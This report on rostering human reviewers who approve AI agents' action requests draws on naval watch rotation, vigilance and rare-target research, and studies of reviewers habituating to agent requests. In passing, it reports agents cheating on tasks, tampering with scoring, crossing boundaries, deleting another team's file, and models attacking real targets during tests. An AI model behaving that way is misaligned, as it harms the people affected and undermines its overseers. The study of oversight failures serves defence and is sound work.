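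According to the Force Operational Notes Newsletter, people who sleep too little every night for weeks also tend to believe they are performing well when they are impaired, and one long sleep doesn't restore them. It contrasts them with people who have been awake for 36 hours, who usually know it and take more care. A review desk therefore can't rely on the simplest safeguard, asking reviewers whether they feel fit to continue. A manager would do better to check how many hours reviewers have actually had free for sleep and how many bad requests they catch.

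Recent reports suggest that the surface fleet hasn't solved the problem. Seck (2026), in *These Navy ships have the most sailor burnout, study finds*, reported in September 2026 on a survey answered by nearly 16,000 sailors, in which exhaustion and stress appeared to be normal across the Navy and worse on some kinds of ship. Cordle (2026), in *Towards a Fatigue Management System for the U.S. Navy*, complains that the service still has no overarching programme for fatigue, nine years after two fatal collisions in which it played a part. He notes that investigators of a 2025 collision involving the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman also named fatigue as a factor and described a "just get it done" atmosphere. Cordle campaigns on the subject, but the investigators' finding is independent of him. Seck (2026), in *‘Light recipes’ tested to combat sailor fatigue at sea*, reported in January that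 the Navy was testing "light recipes" to help sailors' body clocks adjust at sea.

### Reviewers who live ashore

Submarines adopted an 18-hour day because they had three sections, a six-hour limit and nowhere to put more people. A company with an approval queue has none of these constraints, and life on shore makes 6/12 worse. A submariner sees no daylight and lives among people on the same rotation, while a reviewer goes home to daylight and to a family and neighbors who follow the 24-hour day. Daylight would probably keep the reviewer's body clock on local time while the watches kept moving, so the reviewer could never adapt to the midnight watch that came every third day. The commute also comes out of the twelve hours off. With 45 minutes' travel each way, an hour to eat and wash after one watch and another hour before the next, eight and a half hours remain for sleep and everything else.

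The best remedy is one that no ship can use, which is to hire reviewers in several time zones. Three offices about eight hours apart can cover the whole day without anyone working at night. In the northern winter, for example:

| Office | Local shift | Universal time |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 08:00–16:00 | 00:00–08:00 |
| London | 08:00–16:00 | 08:00–16:00 |
| Los Angeles | 08:00–16:00 | 16:00–24:00 |

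In summer, when London and Los Angeles put their clocks forward, Singapore has to start at seven.

Splitting the coverage among three offices needn't take more people. Each office has to cover 2,920 hours a year, which two reviewers can do if each can work about 1,700 hours. That makes six reviewers in total, the same number a single office would need to cover all the hours with any reserve.

However, the reserve is harder to use than in a single office, where whoever is spare can cover any shift. If one of two reviewers in London is ill for a week, the other has seven shifts to cover, and a colleague in Singapore who takes two of them works from four in the afternoon until midnight. Colleagues on the shifts before and after could instead each work four extra hours, but Shattuck and Matsangas cite research in which the risk of an accident after about 12 hours of work was twice the risk after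 eight. Every shift change also becomes a handover between people who may never have met, and some companies can't let staff abroad see their customers' data.

Two offices are enough to get most of the benefit. If London works a day shift and an evening shift that ends at midnight, Singapore can cover the remaining eight hours in its own daytime. Shattuck and Matsangas review research that found accidents are about 15% more likely on afternoon shifts and 30% more likely on night shifts than on morning shifts. Those figures are for workplace accidents, not mistaken approvals, but poor sleep and the low point of the body clock would affect a reviewer too.

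A company with staff in only one place has to put somebody on at night, and it should keep that person's hours the same for weeks at a time. The Force Operational Notes Newsletter advises at least three weeks between changes of shift. Researchers disagree about whether permanent night workers ever adapt fully. The main reason for doubt is that social life pulls workers back towards a daytime schedule, and that pull is stronger in a city than on a ship, so it makes sense to send the night reviewer only the requests that can't wait until morning. Everyone would have a regular bedtime on a schedule of eight hours on and sixteen off, with three people and a spare, or six on and eighteen off, with four people in the rotation.

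6/12 might be the better choice only in a short emergency. The newsletter acknowledges that the first few days of a fixed midnight watch are riskier than the same days on an 18-hour schedule, because one group works every night before their bodies have adjusted. If a company has to watch its agents around the clock for three days during an attack on its network, 6/12 gives each of three reviewers one midnight watch, and everyone can return to normal hours before the lost sleep builds up.

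## Attention during a watch and short reliefs by the spare

A reviewer who slept for eight hours can still start to miss things within half an hour of sitting down. This fatigue builds up with time on task, and a short rest or a different activity may relieve it, whereas fatigue from lack of sleep builds up over days and goes away only with sleep. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, a paper about drivers who use automation, divides task fatigue into an active form, which comes from sustained effort, and a passive form, which comes from watching a system that seldom needs attention. Task fatigue and sleep-related fatigue interact, because people whose attention has flagged are also more prone to drowsiness.

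A roster that protects sleep can therefore make it harder to stay attentive during a watch. The change from 6/12 to 8/16 gave submariners regular bedtimes but kept them at the post two hours longer. The naval arrangement deals with time on task by having the spare relieve the watchstander during the watch.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines. They had extensive training and good reason to concentrate, but according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, they missed more and more signals as the watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

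Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a simple test that Mackworth designed. Participants watched a six-inch pointer move round a plain white surface, one step every second. They had to report when the pointer skipped a step, which it did twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

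People missed many more signals after the first half hour. According to the National Academies, accuracy fell by about 10% at first, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two hours. Participants who took the half-hour break recovered completely. Psychologists call the fall in detection the vigilance decrement, and hundreds of later experiments have looked for it. In many of them, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

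The size of the fall in detection varies. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, compares results from three laboratories that showed people about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to just above 50%.

Mackworth also tried to keep people alert without resting them. Some participants waited for a telephone message while they watched the clock. Waiting made their detection worse overall, but it rose sharply when the message came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Others were told beforehand to be on high alert whenever a marker on a second display entered a danger zone, but this standing instruction made no difference.

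### What gets worse

An observer can miss a signal because it no longer stands out from the background, or because the observer has become more reluctant to report anything doubtful. Klein and Feltmate trace six decades of argument over which of these explains the decline in detection during a watch. False alarm counts often can't distinguish the two. A more reluctant observer gives fewer false alarms, but in many experiments people give almost none from the start, so the number has little room to fall. Growing reluctance then shows up only as missed signals and looks like failing perception. In the watchkeeping experiments of 1968 and 1969, detection varied with body temperature and false alarms hardly changed. The same doubt applies to those results if the men gave few false alarms to begin with.

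In 2016 researchers got round this difficulty by asking people to pick out the names of four-legged creatures from a stream of words. For some participants, they added the names of other creatures as lures, which drew more false alarms. Comparing only the targets with the lures, the researchers found that people became less willing to respond over time but no worse at telling the two apart. Klein and Feltmate think it would be wrong to rule out failing perception in every task, and they cite a 1995 meta-analysis in which perception declined more when the task was more demanding. Newer work tends to support reluctance to respond as the explanation. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, cite an analysis from this year that found changes in willingness to respond, in lapses and in guessing, but none in the ability to tell targets from other items.

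Some of the reluctance may come from what people expect. A 1978 re-examination of 30 published studies supported the idea that people expect too many signals at first, then report fewer until their reports match the true rate. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in the first fifty requests might adjust the same way. A break would undo the adjustment only if the reviewer came back expecting problems again.

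Psychologists also disagree about the cause. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (2026) describes two main groups of theories. Overload theories hold that continuous watching is hard work and uses up a limited mental resource faster than the watcher can replenish it. This view is supported by evidence that accuracy falls further when a task also requires people to hold locations in memory. Underload theories hold that the work is so undemanding that people respond automatically and their minds wander. Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that no single explanation covers all the evidence, and they describe recent experiments in which the performance of more motivated or interested people declined less. On either theory a break should help, but if boredom is the main cause, more interesting work might help as much as rest.

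### Watching for signals and deciding requests

Approval review resembles Mackworth's test in that the work is repetitive and the bad cases are rare. But the pointer's skip in his test was over in a moment, whereas a request stays on the screen until somebody decides it. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) uses "vigilance" only for work with few events, such as driving on an empty highway, and "sustained attention" for the steady processing of many events, as in city traffic. A slow overnight queue is closer to vigilance in this sense, and a busy queue is closer to sustained attention. In either queue, the reviewer has to respond to every request, so a reviewer whose attention fails is more likely to read hastily than to miss a request.

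A face-matching experiment shows how this can happen. In *Face matching in a long task*, Alenezi, Bindemann and colleagues (2015) showed students 1,000 pairs of photographs and asked whether each showed the same person. The students took as long as they liked over each pair, and 25 of them had a compulsory five-minute break after every 200 pairs. Those 25 correctly rejected 73% of the mismatched pairs around the first break, but only 60% around the fourth. Their accuracy on genuine matches stayed at 84–88%. They also worked faster, taking 17.1 minutes over the first 200 pairs and 9.6 minutes over the last 200.

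By the end, these students were getting a minute of rest for every two minutes of work, but they did no better just after a break than just before it. They also did no better overall than a comparison group without compulsory breaks. Changing rooms every 200 pairs didn't stop the decline in another 25 students either. Half of the pairs were mismatches, so the students can't have been adjusting to mismatches being rare. They became more inclined to say "same". However, the groups were small, and each pair appeared five times, which may have encouraged quick answers.

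A much larger study of professionals had a different result. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the work of 360 experts who examined breast X-rays from more than a million women in England. The experts found the same share of cancers throughout a run of up to 200 women without a 20-minute break, which for most of them meant over two hours of work. The average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55 during the run. The share of women recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, almost entirely because the experts raised fewer false alarms. In part of the data, two experts had read each batch in opposite orders, and both showed the same pattern, so the order of the cases doesn't explain these changes.

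In a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss, the number of cancers detected fell slightly over the first hundred cases, by 5%, while the number of false alarms fell by 19%. The students, the English experts and the Norwegian radiologists all became quicker to pass a case as normal, but the effect on how many cancers they detected varied widely. The English experts were recalling about four women for every one with a detectable cancer, so they could drop many doubtful recalls without missing a cancer. A reviewer who refuses almost nothing has few doubtful refusals to drop, so any further reluctance to refuse would probably let bad requests through.

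In the English data, the experts recalled about 5% of women at the start of a working day, and the rate fell as they worked. After a break of 20 minutes or more, it returned to about 4.7%. The break made them more suspicious again, but their extra suspicion produced mostly false alarms. A similar effect could be useful on a review desk, though it would also cause some unnecessary refusals after every relief.

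### Experiments on breaks

In tasks like Mackworth's, most of the evidence favours breaks, including very short ones. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1958 experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. In *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement*, one-minute breaks between blocks of work brought performance back towards its earlier level. The type of break may not matter much, since *Modulating break types induces divergent low band EEG processes during post-break improvement* reports that rest and exercise restored vigilance about equally.

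Breaks do not always restore attention. In *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, people watched for 30 minutes, took a break, and watched for ten more. After the break, they were still significantly worse at telling signals from background than in their first ten minutes, and not detectably better than just before the break. Some of the disagreement between studies may be noise. According to *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World*, tasks with rare targets measure performance less reliably than tasks in which people respond continuously, because they record only a few responses in a given time.

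Airport security provides the best evidence from work that resembles a review desk, because screeners have to pass or reject every bag. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) compared screeners who worked through an hour of simulated cabin baggage with others who took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. Neither group's performance declined over the hour, but the breaks did reduce distress. *Should security officers be limited to 20 minutes of X-ray image screening?* (Sterchi, 2023) describes that reduction as small but statistically significant.

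*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Taylor-Phillips et al., 2023) followed this up with four months of observation of 22 screeners at an international airport. Some kept to the usual 20 minutes, while others could work for up to an hour and stop when they chose. The two groups detected the same share of the simulated threats that the airport mixed in with real bags. Detection declined with time when images arrived quickly, but there was little sign of this at low or medium load. The screeners who chose when to stop also reported feeling more engaged. A manager with only one spare should therefore probably send that person in when the queue is busy.

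These experiments measured how a break affects the person who takes it, and none tested relief by another person. On a ship or a review desk, someone else works the post during the break. If the replacement has just rested, the work may benefit from both that rest and the first person's break, but each extra relief requires another handover, which carries some risk.

### Limits in other trades

European rules let airport screeners review X-ray images of passengers' baggage for at most 20 minutes at a time. Screeners must then take a break or change to another task. Buser and colleagues describe the limit as a precaution not backed by clear evidence about how long screeners can keep up their performance, and their own results suggest that it could be longer. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention a stricter rule in cervical screening, a break every 10 to 15 minutes. They doubt that laboratory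 findings justify such limits and would let breast-screening experts choose their own breaks.

Air traffic controllers work for much longer at a time. The review *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* (Terenzi, Ricciardi and Di Nocera, 2022) recommends a break after every two hours of continuous work. It suggests about half an hour of rest for each two hours on day shifts, and longer, more frequent breaks at night. These recommendations are not legal limits, and according to the review, differences in airspace and traffic make a single standard impossible. One study it cites found that controllers were making more effort and performing worse after two and a half to three hours. Two others found that a break improved attention only for the first half hour back at work.

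Naval guidance uses longer periods still. The Naval Postgraduate School tells supervisors that people find it easier to stay alert for three hours than for six, and that shorter watches are better. The U.S. Navy's submarine newsletter suggests a break in the middle of eight-hour watches, but that still leaves nearly four hours on either side. If Mackworth's results apply, most of the vigilance decrement on a three-hour watch will occur in the first half hour. The naval advice is better suited to the tiredness and hunger that build slowly over a long watch than to this early decline.

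### Three review posts and four people

Suppose a section has three review posts and four qualified people, and the manager wants nobody to review for more than 90 minutes at a stretch. One person has to be off at any time, so everybody can work for 90 minutes and then rest for 30. A relief takes place every half hour, when the person coming back from a break takes the post of the person whose turn it is to rest. With reviewers A, B, C and D, the watch begins like this:

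| Time since the start | Post 1 | Post 2 | Post 3 | Resting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:30 | B | C | D | A |
| 0:30–1:00 | A | C | D | B |
| 1:00–1:30 | A | B | D | C |
| 1:30–2:00 | A | B | C | D |
| 2:00–2:30 | D | B | C | A |

The breaks continue in the same order. A's first break comes before any work and D's last comes at the end of the watch, so the four should swap places from one watch to the next. This pattern needs 11 reliefs in six hours, compared with three in the simpler rotation that changes one person every 90 minutes, but it avoids that rotation's longest stretches of work without a break.

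This roster meets the recommendation for air traffic controllers, but 90 minutes is four and a half times the European limit for X-ray screening. The same four people could work shorter stretches if they changed over more often. They would still rest for a quarter of the time, so their breaks would shrink too:

| Time between reliefs | Longest stretch of review | Break | Reliefs in six hours |
|---|---|---|---|
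| 30 minutes | 90 minutes | 30 minutes | 11 |
| 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 35 |
| 6 minutes 40 seconds | 20 minutes | 6 minutes 40 seconds | 53 |

The last row satisfies the 20-minute X-ray limit but would be impractical. With the ten-minute breaks that Buser and colleagues tested, reviewers would spend a third of their time away from the queue, and three posts would need four and a half people. A desk could meet the limit and waste less of reviewers' time by giving them other useful work for those ten minutes, as the European rule allows, but it would still need enough people to keep the posts staffed.

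By a rough calculation, the 90-minute roster would raise the average catch rate over six hours from about 76% without relief to about 79%. This assumes that a reviewer catches 85% of bad requests in the first half hour after a rest and 75% from then on, as in the best of the three laboratory results, and that half an hour off restores the reviewer completely, as it did in Mackworth's test. Working in 30-minute stretches would keep the rate at 85%, but only if ten minutes' rest worked as well as thirty. Relief may not help if reviewers behave more like the breast-screening experts, who kept finding the same share of cancers. If they behave like the students matching faces, their catch rate will keep falling whether they rest or not.

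That range is too wide to justify a fourth person on each section before anyone has measured attention at the desk itself. A company can do this fairly cheaply by recording how long each reviewer has been at the post when a seeded test (a known bad request placed harmlessly in the queue) comes up. If the catch rate falls after 40 minutes, the manager can schedule the relief for then. If it doesn't fall, reviewers can decide when to stop, up to a limit such as two hours.

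Night watches may need a different pattern. Terenzi and colleagues describe a study in New Zealand in which 28 controllers could take a 40-minute nap during a night shift. They slept for only about 20 minutes on average but performed better afterwards, though not for the whole shift. Other researchers they cite advise waiting 20 to 30 minutes after a nap before demanding work. The nap and the wait together take at least an hour, and with four people covering three posts, an hour's break for each person means three hours of continuous review. A manager who wants night reviewers to nap must accept these longer stretches, close a post when the queue is quiet, or bring in a fifth person.

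## Why reviewers come to approve without reading, and what rotation changes

Sleep and breaks restore a reviewer's attention, but after several hundred harmless requests, even an alert person expects the next one to be harmless. Reviewers rubber-stamp partly out of habit, and partly because they trust an agent that is usually right, rarely see a bad request and feel pressure to keep the work moving. All of these can affect a fully rested reviewer.

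### Habit

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a prompt that keeps appearing without consequence. Some of the best evidence about it comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

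A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If one request in a hundred is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of requests and a reviewer who never looks approves 100%. It is more telling that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work. Some of those rejections are about design rather than danger, but they suggest that people still read critically when a question seems worth their time.

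Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, an AI model that checks each action in place of a person, blocked 89% of the same commands.

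Anthropic published these results to justify making the classifier the default, and the testers were working in a practice environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Part of the decline during a session is probably ordinary vigilance decrement, and the testers who clicked fastest may have been the most likely to reach 50 prompts. But even early in a session, testers approved five out of six dangerous commands, which tiredness is unlikely to explain. They had come to write code, and the prompts interrupted them. A reviewer whose job is to read requests should do better, at least at first.

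People do sometimes stop harmful actions. To test an early version of the classifier, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped and an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. The classifier would have allowed 17% of them, or about nine. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked real people and organisations during the UK AI Security Institute's tests, so even a single refusal could be valuable. In the large experiment, though, the testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. A casual reviewer therefore adds little to an automatic check, although Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

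Two other experiments from 2026 deal with the design of approval requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers each decided 12 requests on one of four screens. Two of the screens showed the same facts, but one listed them by time and the other grouped them by what the agent's actions would add up to, so any difference between them would come from the arrangement alone. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) took people through a simulated day in which an assistant attempted 18 actions. Some participants decided every action, some were asked only when the assistant was unsure, and others set standing rules beforehand. Such short sessions can help a company choose a screen, but they can't show how someone will use it after a month of deciding requests every day.

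### Trust in an agent that is usually right

It is sensible to check a reliable agent less closely than an unreliable one, because checking takes time. But people also tend to accept an automated system's suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on experienced programmers who assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts work until the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a fault, which is when the company most needs a reviewer.

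An approval request also shows the reviewer the agent's answer first, and people are more likely to agree with a proposal if they see it before forming their own view. For the few most consequential requests, a desk could show the reviewer the task and ask what the agent should do next before revealing the agent's proposal. Mitchell and colleagues list this kind of advance commitment among their remedies, but it would be far too slow to use for every request.

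Mitchell and colleagues' larger claim is that overseeing an automated system weakens the ability to oversee it. They take the idea from Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described it as an "irony of automation" that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less able they are to step in when it fails. A database engineer who now only approves an agent's changes may gradually lose the knowledge that made them a good reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that a loop could form in which tired people approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, and developers who train agents on those approvals get more such summaries. Some of their evidence for lost skill comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, so nobody yet knows how quickly reviewers would lose theirs.

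### The rarity of bad requests

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, describes an experiment in which volunteers searched for tools in cluttered pictures resembling luggage X-rays. They missed a larger share of the tools when 2% of the pictures contained one than when 50% did, and they raised fewer false alarms. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in Wolfe and colleagues' first work on the subject, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

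Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Wolfe and colleagues added 100 breast X-rays, half of them showing cancer, to a hospital's normal workload over many months. Screening normally finds cancer in only three or four of every thousand women, so cancer stayed rare even with the additions. Radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers, but only 12% when they read the same cases as a separate set in which half had cancer.

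People seem to miss rare targets mainly because they become reluctant to report them. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much readier to answer "absent", but they didn't become reliably worse at telling targets from other items. Professionals showed no detectable advantage over novices. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, possibly because weaker results went unpublished, so the average effect may be exaggerated.

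The shift was larger when people learned after each answer whether they had been right, because most of that feedback confirmed that nothing was there. Reviewers seldom get explicit feedback on an approval, so rarity may affect them less than it affects people in the laboratory. But they get similar feedback whenever an approved action causes no visible trouble.

The rarity of each kind of target also matters. In a luggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who regularly sees agents delete the wrong file might stay alert to deletions but miss the year's only attempt to copy customer data to an outside server.

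Some of these misses may be easy to prevent. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people searching for rare targets often knew they had seen one but had answered too fast, and caught the mistake when they had a chance to correct it. An approval system could give reviewers that chance by holding each approved action for a few seconds. The delay wouldn't help reviewers who weren't thinking about the task at all. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention.

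Other remedies have mostly disappointed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists failed remedies, including forcing people to wait before answering and showing them which parts of a picture they hadn't looked at. Studies disagree about whether a second searcher helps. Becker and colleagues had more success when they mixed in extra targets, much like seeded tests, but people improved only at finding targets that resembled the extra ones.

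### How rare bad requests might be

Some agents make bad requests far more often than others. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, and the rates ran from 0.8% to 62.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected among the forms of cheating. In one run, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using.

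These are rates per run, and a reviewer sees individual requests. Suppose that each run produces 50 approval requests and that a run with cheating contains one bad request. The rates for six of the models, three of them from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), would then translate as follows:

| Model | Runs with cheating | Bad requests, if a run has 50 |
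|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1 in 6,250 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 1 in 1,220 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 1 in 625 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 1 in 269 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 1 in 98 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 1 in 80 |

Gray Swan built the scenarios to test for cheating, so ordinary work would probably produce less of it. Even at the rates in the table, only about 1% of the worst model's requests would be bad. Wolfe's volunteers missed 30% of targets when targets were that rare. A reviewer who decided 200 requests a day would see two or three bad ones a day from that model, and about one a month from the best model.

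Cheating is harder for a reviewer to find in the best model's runs, but the company is still much safer with that model. If a reviewer missed 30% of the worst model's cheating, about 19 in 100 runs would contain cheating that nobody stopped. With the best model, 0.8 in 100 would, even if the reviewer approved everything. Choosing a better agent can therefore reduce unstopped cheating more than any reviewer roster can.

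A company can also filter the queue so that a larger share of the requests reviewers see are bad. Suppose 100 requests in 100,000 are bad, and a classifier flags 89% of the bad ones and 0.4% of the good ones. Both rates are Anthropic's, though from different tests. The reviewer then receives 489 requests, of which 89, or 18%, are bad. The other 11 bad requests go through unreviewed, but reviewers who read the whole queue and performed like Anthropic's testers would let 86 through.

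### Pressure to keep the work moving

Refusing a request usually causes the reviewer some immediate trouble, such as a delay or having to explain the refusal, while a bad approval may never affect them. When people supervise their own agents, refusing delays their own work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

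A review desk removes some of this pressure, but managers can easily bring it back by ranking reviewers by how many requests they decide per hour, or by letting the agents' owners complain directly to the reviewer who refused a request. Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating reviewers from anyone who benefits from an approval, and dropping targets that reward volume. A desk that recruits reviewers from the teams that run the agents gets people who understand the work but loses some of that separation.

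### Eleven thousand reviews of agents' code

The longest record of people reviewing agents' work comes from open-source software. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, June 2026) studied pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code that somebody normally reviews before they are added. The data covered 207 days in 2025 for projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. The study focused on the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents, 11,429 reviews in all.

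A reviewer on GitHub can approve a proposed change, request changes or only comment. Yu and colleagues compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half and found that the share ending in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. When they divided each person's reviews into ten equal stages and pooled the results, approval rose from 27.9% in the first stage to 42.4% in the last, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%.

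Yu and colleagues judged scrutiny mainly by reviewers' comments on particular lines of code. These fell from 1.01 per review in the first stage to 0.79 in the last, and the number of words fell from 18.6 to 13.5. The typical wait between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. They think a growing backlog is a more likely explanation for the longer wait than slower reading.

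The rise in approval differed between agents:

| Agent | Reviewers | Approval in first half | Change in second half (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 241 | 28.1% | +9.1 | +5.8 to +12.3 |
| Devin | 95 | 33.0% | +3.8 | −0.8 to +8.3 |
| Codex | 51 | 35.5% | +1.8 | −6.4 to +9.6 |
| Cursor | 18 | 39.8% | −1.4 | −14.8 to +10.3 |

Only Copilot's interval excludes zero. Devin's data are consistent with either a rise or no change, though Yu and colleagues call its rise clear too. The Codex and Cursor groups are too small to support firm conclusions.

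Not all reviewers became more approving. While 52% did, 28% became less approving and 20% didn't change, so a manager who assumed that everyone drifts towards approval would be wrong about nearly half of them. Nobody knows why the 28% became stricter. They may have been more careful, had a bad experience that made them suspicious, or worked on projects where the agents did badly.

### Habit or justified trust

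Reviewers would have been right to approve more of the agents' code if it was getting better, so Yu and colleagues tried several ways to rule this out. For each reviewer with enough variation in their decisions, they estimated how approval changed with the number of reviews the person had done and with the date. If the agents had generally improved, approval should have risen with the date, but it rose with experience and hardly at all with the date. The typical pull request didn't get smaller either, so smaller changes don't explain the rise in approval.

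In January 2025, reviewers in the same projects approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's. By June, their approval rate was about ten percentage points higher for agents' code than for people's. If reviewers had become more lenient in general, both rates would have risen, but approval of human code fell.

Yu and colleagues base their argument for habituation mainly on reviewers' comments. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote about half a comment fewer per review than before, while those whose rate barely changed wrote about as many. Yu and colleagues reason that people with justified trust would approve more but still inspect as closely.

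This is the weakest step, because a comment usually points out something to fix. If the code improves, a reviewer who reads every line will approve more and comment less. The number of comments therefore depends on both the faults in the code and the reviewers' effort. Separating the two would require a measure of the faults, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge they did not have.

Experience could also improve the code. Some reviewers had probably given the agent its task, and people who have worked with an agent for months tend to give it clearer instructions. Approval would then rise with experience even if the reviewer's standards stayed the same. Experience is also hard to separate from the date, because both increase together and the typical person did only 17 reviews.

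The study establishes that many people become more approving of agents' work as they review more of it, and the pattern fits habituation. It can't show how many bad changes got through. Even in the last stage, reviewers approved fewer than half of the pull requests, compared with 97% approval in Claude Code. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence of rubber-stamping because Anthropic knew which command was dangerous.

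### Two kinds of rotation

Yu and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues recommend different kinds of rotation. Yu and colleagues want to keep any one person from doing too large a share of the agent reviews. Mitchell and colleagues want people to move to other tasks, or to alternate between doing a task with AI and doing it unaided. They use "shifts" to mean sharing oversight among several people so that each can rest, which is closer to a naval watch rotation. Neither group tested any of these arrangements. *Habituation at the Gate* observes people at their usual work, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper.

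Adding a fourth reviewer to a queue shared by three cuts each person's share of the requests from a third to a quarter. If habituation depends on how many requests a person has decided, the change would delay habituation without preventing it, since four reviewers would take 40 days to become as habituated as three would in 30.

The delay could be much shorter in practice. Anthropic's testers got worse within about 50 prompts. The typical person in Yu and colleagues' study did 17 reviews, and approval rose between the first half and the second, so the rise appeared after eight or nine reviews. A pull request takes longer to read than a single command, but a reviewer on a busy desk could still do more than 50 reviews in their first watch.

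Rotating reviewers through the same queue has a lasting benefit only if they recover while away from it. Habituated responses often recover after a pause, at least partly, but nobody seems to have measured how long this takes for approval requests. If one night is enough, any roster with proper rest will work. If recovery takes a week, the twelve hours off in 6/12 will achieve very little, and so will a half-hour break covered by the spare.

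Moving reviewers from one agent's requests to another's may not help either. Yu and colleagues found that, among people who had reviewed several agents, approval rose by similar amounts for Codex, Copilot and Devin (8.7 to 9.8 points). The numbers were small, but they suggest that people relax towards agents in general. Reviewers on the same projects didn't relax towards human code, so reviewing colleagues' work for a while might be a better change.

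The case for doing the task unaided is stronger because it also addresses lost skill. An engineer who spends a week changing databases by hand practices the work, runs into its dangers and sees what a sensible command looks like. That should help with requests that an alert but out-of-practice reviewer would misjudge. But bad requests will still be just as rare, so the engineer will return to the same difficult search for them.

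Keeping a spare gives reviewers time away from the queue, a benefit the staffing figures don't capture. Four people taking equal turns on 6/18 all review every day. If three review while the fourth is the spare, and they rotate weekly, each person gets one week in four away from the queue and can spend it doing the underlying work. The spare can still cover for a sick colleague, but then loses part of that week. On shore, a sixth full-time reviewer provides enough reserve time to give each of the six about six weeks of other work a year, if that time isn't needed for anything else.

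A company should find out whether the weeks away help before it gives up the shorter hours of equal turns. It can compare each reviewer's catch rate on seeded tests in the last days before a week away and the first days back, and see how long any improvement lasts. If catch rates don't improve, and reviewers don't need the unaided work to maintain their skills, the fourth person would be more useful taking a regular turn.

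## How much review work a spare can absorb

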